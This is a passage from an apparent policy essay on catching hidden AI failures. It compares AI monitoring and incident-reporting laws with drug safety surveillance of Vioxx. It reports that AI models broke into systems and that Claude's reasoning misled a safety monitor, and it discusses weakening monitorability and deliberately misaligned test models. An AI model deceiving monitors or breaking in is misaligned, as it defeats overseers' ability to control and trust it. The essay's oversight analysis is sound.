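That reason also gets weaker with each release. METR's June tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive non-public data for this review, unlike in October. According to SiliconANGLE,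 the concern begins when AI doubles the pace of progress, a point Anthropic thought its models had not reached. Speeding up research is different from deceiving people, but both become easier for a model that can work reliably for a long time.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If models slip less often and monitors catch a smaller share of the slips, both changes raise *c*.

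The inconsistency argument has a bigger gap. A model would need self-control to pass up 1,000 chances to misbehave, but one with context-dependent misalignment might misbehave only in a situation that none of its tests or users had created, and it would have nothing to hide until then. Similarly, Waymo's software drove millions of miles without revealing its school-bus fault because the fault could appear only when a car met a school bus.

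### Measuring *c* directly

A company can train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its usual checks expose them, instead of waiting for a longer record. If the checks expose all of 20 such models, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on *c* for models of that kind. A clean result on a new model would then reduce a 5% probability of danger to 0.8% or less.

In its August report, Anthropic writes that it had managed to make models pervasively misaligned, but their misbehaviour was not subtle, so it expects that it would notice similar misbehaviour in a production model. It also doubts that ordinary training would produce anything so severe, although it became less confident of this after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

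The argument is weakest in assuming that a natural flaw would resemble the planted ones. People plant the flaws they can think of, and conspicuous flaws are easier to build and verify. If there is a 50% chance that a natural flaw would be different enough for the checks to always miss it, *c* could be as high as 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1, or 57.5%, and the same clean result could leave the probability of danger at 2.9%. Outsiders could make the exercise more convincing by designing the flawed models and mixing them with ordinary ones without telling the company's testers which are which. The company would also have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, because checks that expose one model may not expose a more capable one.

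## Incident reporting: the drug Vioxx and the new AI laws

Drug regulators dealt with hidden failures long before AI companies did. The trials a drug must pass before sale are too small and short to reveal every harm, so regulators keep monitoring it afterwards. About 4% of new drugs are later withdrawn because of serious side effects that the trials missed, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The painkiller Vioxx is one of the best-known examples.

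### A painkiller with 80 million users

Merck began selling Vioxx, its brand name for rofecoxib, in May 1999. The drug relieved arthritis pain with less stomach damage than older painkillers, and more than 80 million people took it over the next five years.

An early warning came from VIGOR, a trial in which Merck compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of this class of drugs, reports that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries but more heart attacks. No group took a placebo, so it was unclear whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports a fivefold difference in heart attacks. To explain the whole difference,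 naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In February 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepared two reports on possible heart problems, but it required Merck only to add precautions to the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

A trial with a different purpose settled the question. APPROVe tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and randomly assigned 2,586 patients to the drug or a placebo. Blood clots caused 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on Vioxx and 26 among those on the placebo. The test for rare events in an A/B test also works here:

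(46 − 26) / √(46 + 26) ≈ 2.4

That is above the usual threshold of 1.96. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after 72 events in a randomised trial had established a risk that five years of use by 80 million people had not.

Nobody knows exactly how many people Vioxx harmed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites a 2005 estimate by Graham and colleagues of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million events worldwide, which is the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients multiplied by 80 million users. That is probably too high, because many people took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients did, although ordinary users also included people with heart disease, whose risk was already higher.

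### Why doctors' reports could not settle it

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports from doctors and patients who suspect it has harmed someone. These reports are good at revealing rare, distinctive side effects. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and it gives 50 of them a skin disease that normally affects one person in a million. A doctor who saw a case would suspect the drug, and even three reports would stand out.

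Now suppose the drug raises the risk of a heart attack by 20%, and 1% of these patients would have had one anyway. There will be 12,000 heart attacks instead of 10,000. The 2,000 extra heart attacks are 40 times the number of skin disease cases, but a doctor with 50 such patients would see only one extra heart attack in ten years. A heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis is not surprising, so the doctor has no particular reason to report it.

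Doctors often fail to report even the harms they could recognise. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with more thorough counts. A median of 94% of side effects went unreported, a detection probability of about 6%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the figure was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening disease in which the skin peels away, over six years. Doctors had reported 4% of them.

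A regulator could correct for under-reporting if it were constant, but it varies widely. In the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, so 60 reports could mean about 330 cases or 3,000. It can also change over time. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) recall in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, which training or publicity can alter. In the heart attack example, doctors who reported 6% of heart attacks would send in 720 reports instead of the usual 600. If the share they reported fell to 5%, the total would be 600 again, despite the 2,000 extra heart attacks.

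Regulators get around part of this problem with disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with other reports. They calculate

share of the drug's reports that mention a side effect / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 30 of a drug's 1,000 reports (3%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 3. A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases. The calculation doesn't require the number of people who took the drug. It also works when most side effects go unreported, because if doctors report 6% of every kind, the 6% cancels out. A news story can distort the ratio by prompting doctors to report one side effect more often than others.

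The method can also miss a modest increase in the risk of a common illness. If heart attacks make up 5% of the reports about other drugs, they would make up about 6% of the reports about a drug that raises the risk by 20%. The ratio would be 1.2, too low to prompt an investigation. Even a high ratio is only a reason to look more closely, because it gives no estimate of how often the drug causes harm.

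### What medical records add

In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could look for drug harms without someone having to suspect them first. The system, called Sentinel, searches insurance claims and medical records. Insurers and health care organisations keep the records on their own computers, run the FDA's queries and send back mostly totals.

The records list everyone who collected a prescription, including those who stayed well, so the FDA knows the exposure. It can also calculate the same rate for similar patients on another drug. In the heart attack example, 50,000 patients in each group would be enough. The FDA should expect about 600 heart attacks among those on the drug and 500 in the comparison group, and (600 − 500) / √(600 + 500) is about 3.0, well above the threshold. The comparison works even if no doctor connects a heart attack with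 the drug. Patients on the two drugs may still differ in ways that the records don't show, so a randomised trial is still better evidence.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether records of this kind could have revealed Vioxx's risk sooner. Using a large British general practice database, they compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug. The difference became statistically significant in May 2002, with three years of data, more than two years before the withdrawal.

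The researchers also compared each patient with themselves, checking whether they were more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This kept differences between patients, such as smoking history, from affecting the result. After only two years of data, the comparison showed a significant increase in risk, to nearly four times as high with Vioxx. That early figure is probably too high because Vioxx was new, so more people were taking it in later months than in earlier ones whether or not it was dangerous. The comparison with other patients avoided this problem by matching them by date.

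Both results also benefit from hindsight, because the researchers knew which drug and which illnesses to examine. A regulator that checked 1,000 harmless combinations of drug and illness would find about 25 that looked harmful by chance, and would have to investigate those too. VIGOR shows that even a correct warning may not lead to action if people can find an innocent explanation for it.

### What public AI incident databases count

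AI harms differ in the same way. If a search engine tells people to eat rocks, anyone can see the fault and report it. But if a chatbot made depression 20% more common among its users, nobody could tell which of them would have become depressed anyway.

Public databases are therefore better at collecting distinctive failures. Editors of the AI Incident Database review submissions and group reports about the same event into one numbered incident, which can be an alleged harm or a near miss. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and group news stories. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) credit such databases with helping people classify and quantify AI harms. But the databases count only events that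 somebody wrote about, and they do not record how many people used the system without trouble.

A rising count therefore doesn't show a rising rate, because wider use or more press coverage can raise the count even while AI systems become safer. Knowing how widely a product is used rules out some explanations for a rise. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports to the FDA of serious side effects rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Prescriptions must have grown by about 40%, and reports per prescription by about 86%. Growth in drug use alone can't explain the increase, but riskier drugs, sicker patients or more diligent reporting could. This calculation isn't possible with the AI databases, because they have no equivalent of the prescription count.

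### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

New laws require companies to report some of their own incidents. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for general-purpose models from companies that choose to sign it.

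California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarizes New York's final text and compares it with California's.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
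| Who receives reports | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as California |
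| Usual time limit | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The same, with 5 days for cybersecurity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymous totals, yearly from 2027 | Anonymous totals, from 2028 |

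Both states also require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026. A 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex) postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the duty to report incidents covers no systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reports in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

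All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company that doesn't search its logs may never face one. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August. The seven months before anyone looked would have mattered much more than whether the deadline was 72 hours or 15 days.

The definitions also exclude many incidents. That summer's break-ins would probably not have counted in California or New York, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below the $1 billion that both states treat as catastrophic. The broader EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, which could include breaches during testing. It also covers serious harm to mental health, but only if the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed. A chatbot could therefore make a common illness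 more common, as Vioxx did, without the company having to report a single case.

### Exposure, verification and near misses

None of the four regimes requires a company to state in an incident report how much people used the system. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. If the state's 2028 summary mentions three incidents, readers won't be able to calculate a rate or tell whether one company was responsible for all three. New York's office can issue rules requiring more information, so it could add usage figures without a new law.

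The EU's high-risk rules come closest to producing exposure figures. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* quotes the duty to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. A company could hardly do this well without recording how much people used the system. But the data stay with the company unless an authority asks for them, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* excludes police forces' sensitive operational data, even though police use of AI can do serious harm. The Commission is due to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027 and could use it to recommend a standard measure of exposure. Without one, authorities will struggle to spot harmful patterns early, which is the aim stated in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI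 Act* (2025).

On paper, the EU also has the strongest outside verification. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, order companies to keep data and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies that sign the code must also give the AI Office any available reports by independent evaluators of their models. Those reports can show what a model did in tests, but not whether the company found all its incidents.

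In California and New York, nobody routinely checks a company's logs. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, but only if it learns that an incident happened. Both states also let the public report incidents, but this helps only with incidents that people outside the company can see.

The EU's high-risk rules do not require companies to report near misses. California's and New York's laws require reports of one kind, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no harm follows. The EU code asks for data on near misses only if the company can reasonably connect them to a serious incident that has already occurred. Under such a rule, NASA would have had to report its damaged O-rings only after losing Challenger. A better provision in the code, according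 to its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, can oblige a company to revise its safety report after a near miss if the company itself judges that the near miss seriously weakens the case for considering the model safe.

### Incidents beyond the largest developers

Reports from the largest developers also miss what other people do with AI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise an October memo to New York on this problem, published by the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that a computing-power threshold is a poor way to decide which systems to monitor, because more efficient models can become dangerous without crossing it. They would instead look at how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

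Matias and Zhang's strongest argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs of what it does on other people's computers, so these incidents would go unreported under a law that requires only developers to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents and those that use them. This would find more incidents, but it would not give an incident rate, because downloads are a poor measure of how much people use a model.

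They also point out that AI has no common standards for reporting or analysing incidents, and that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, which is plausible given that Claude's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors during the summer's break-ins.

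### Linking incidents to use

Stein and colleagues propose connecting data that different organisations now hold on who uses a model, how people use it, and what harm results. Cloud companies and model developers know how much computing each customer uses. Companies that build applications know what people do with them. Hospitals, employers and the people affected know about the harm. Governments could start by requesting a few figures, such as the volume of use by industry, by region and by purpose.

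Even rough usage figures would change how a regulator interprets incident counts. Suppose it receives 30 reports about AI that screened 3 million job applications and 20 about AI that answered 200,000 medical questions. The screening AI drew more reports, but the medical AI's rate was ten times as high, at one per 10,000 questions compared with one per 100,000 applications. The regulator would still need to know whether patients are more likely than job applicants to notice and report a failure. They may well be, because rejected applicants often don't know that software made the decision.

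Finding an increase in a common illness would require more than usage totals. Stein and colleagues suggest, for example, comparing economic outcomes with AI use across regions. Such comparisons are weak evidence, because regions that use more AI also differ in income, age and many other ways. Sentinel works because it links each person's prescriptions to their heart attacks.

If users agreed to link their chatbot and medical records, researchers could study chatbots much as Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied Vioxx. They could compare each person's chatbot use in the weeks before a psychiatric admission with the same person's use in earlier months. The main difficulty would be that someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness.

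Privacy is the most serious objection to linking these data. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, warn that governments could limit political freedom by scanning citizens' conversations. But a regulator can calculate a rate without seeing the conversations. A company can count them by purpose and send only the totals, as Sentinel's partners do with medical records, and leave out groups so small that someone could identify a person. Linking individual records is more intrusive and should require consent, though the people who consent may not be typical. Stein and Dunlop also mention the option of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, which would protect ordinary users better but miss the harms of personal chatbots.

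Monitoring also costs money, and Stein and colleagues caution that industry-funded monitoring can be poor. Usage totals should be fairly cheap to collect, since companies already need them for billing and to plan chip purchases. Investigating incidents costs more. A levy on large developers could pay for investigators the companies do not choose, and small firms could file a short standard form.

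Companies may also object that disclosing usage by industry would show competitors where to find customers. Stein and Dunlop point to Britain, where card companies give anonymised payment data to the Office for National Statistics, which publishes the results for research. A regulator could likewise receive detailed figures in confidence and publish broader ones. It should not promise complete secrecy, however. Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality in other industries has set commercial interests against public safety. The case for keeping total use secret is even weaker, since OpenAI already announces its number of weekly users to investors.
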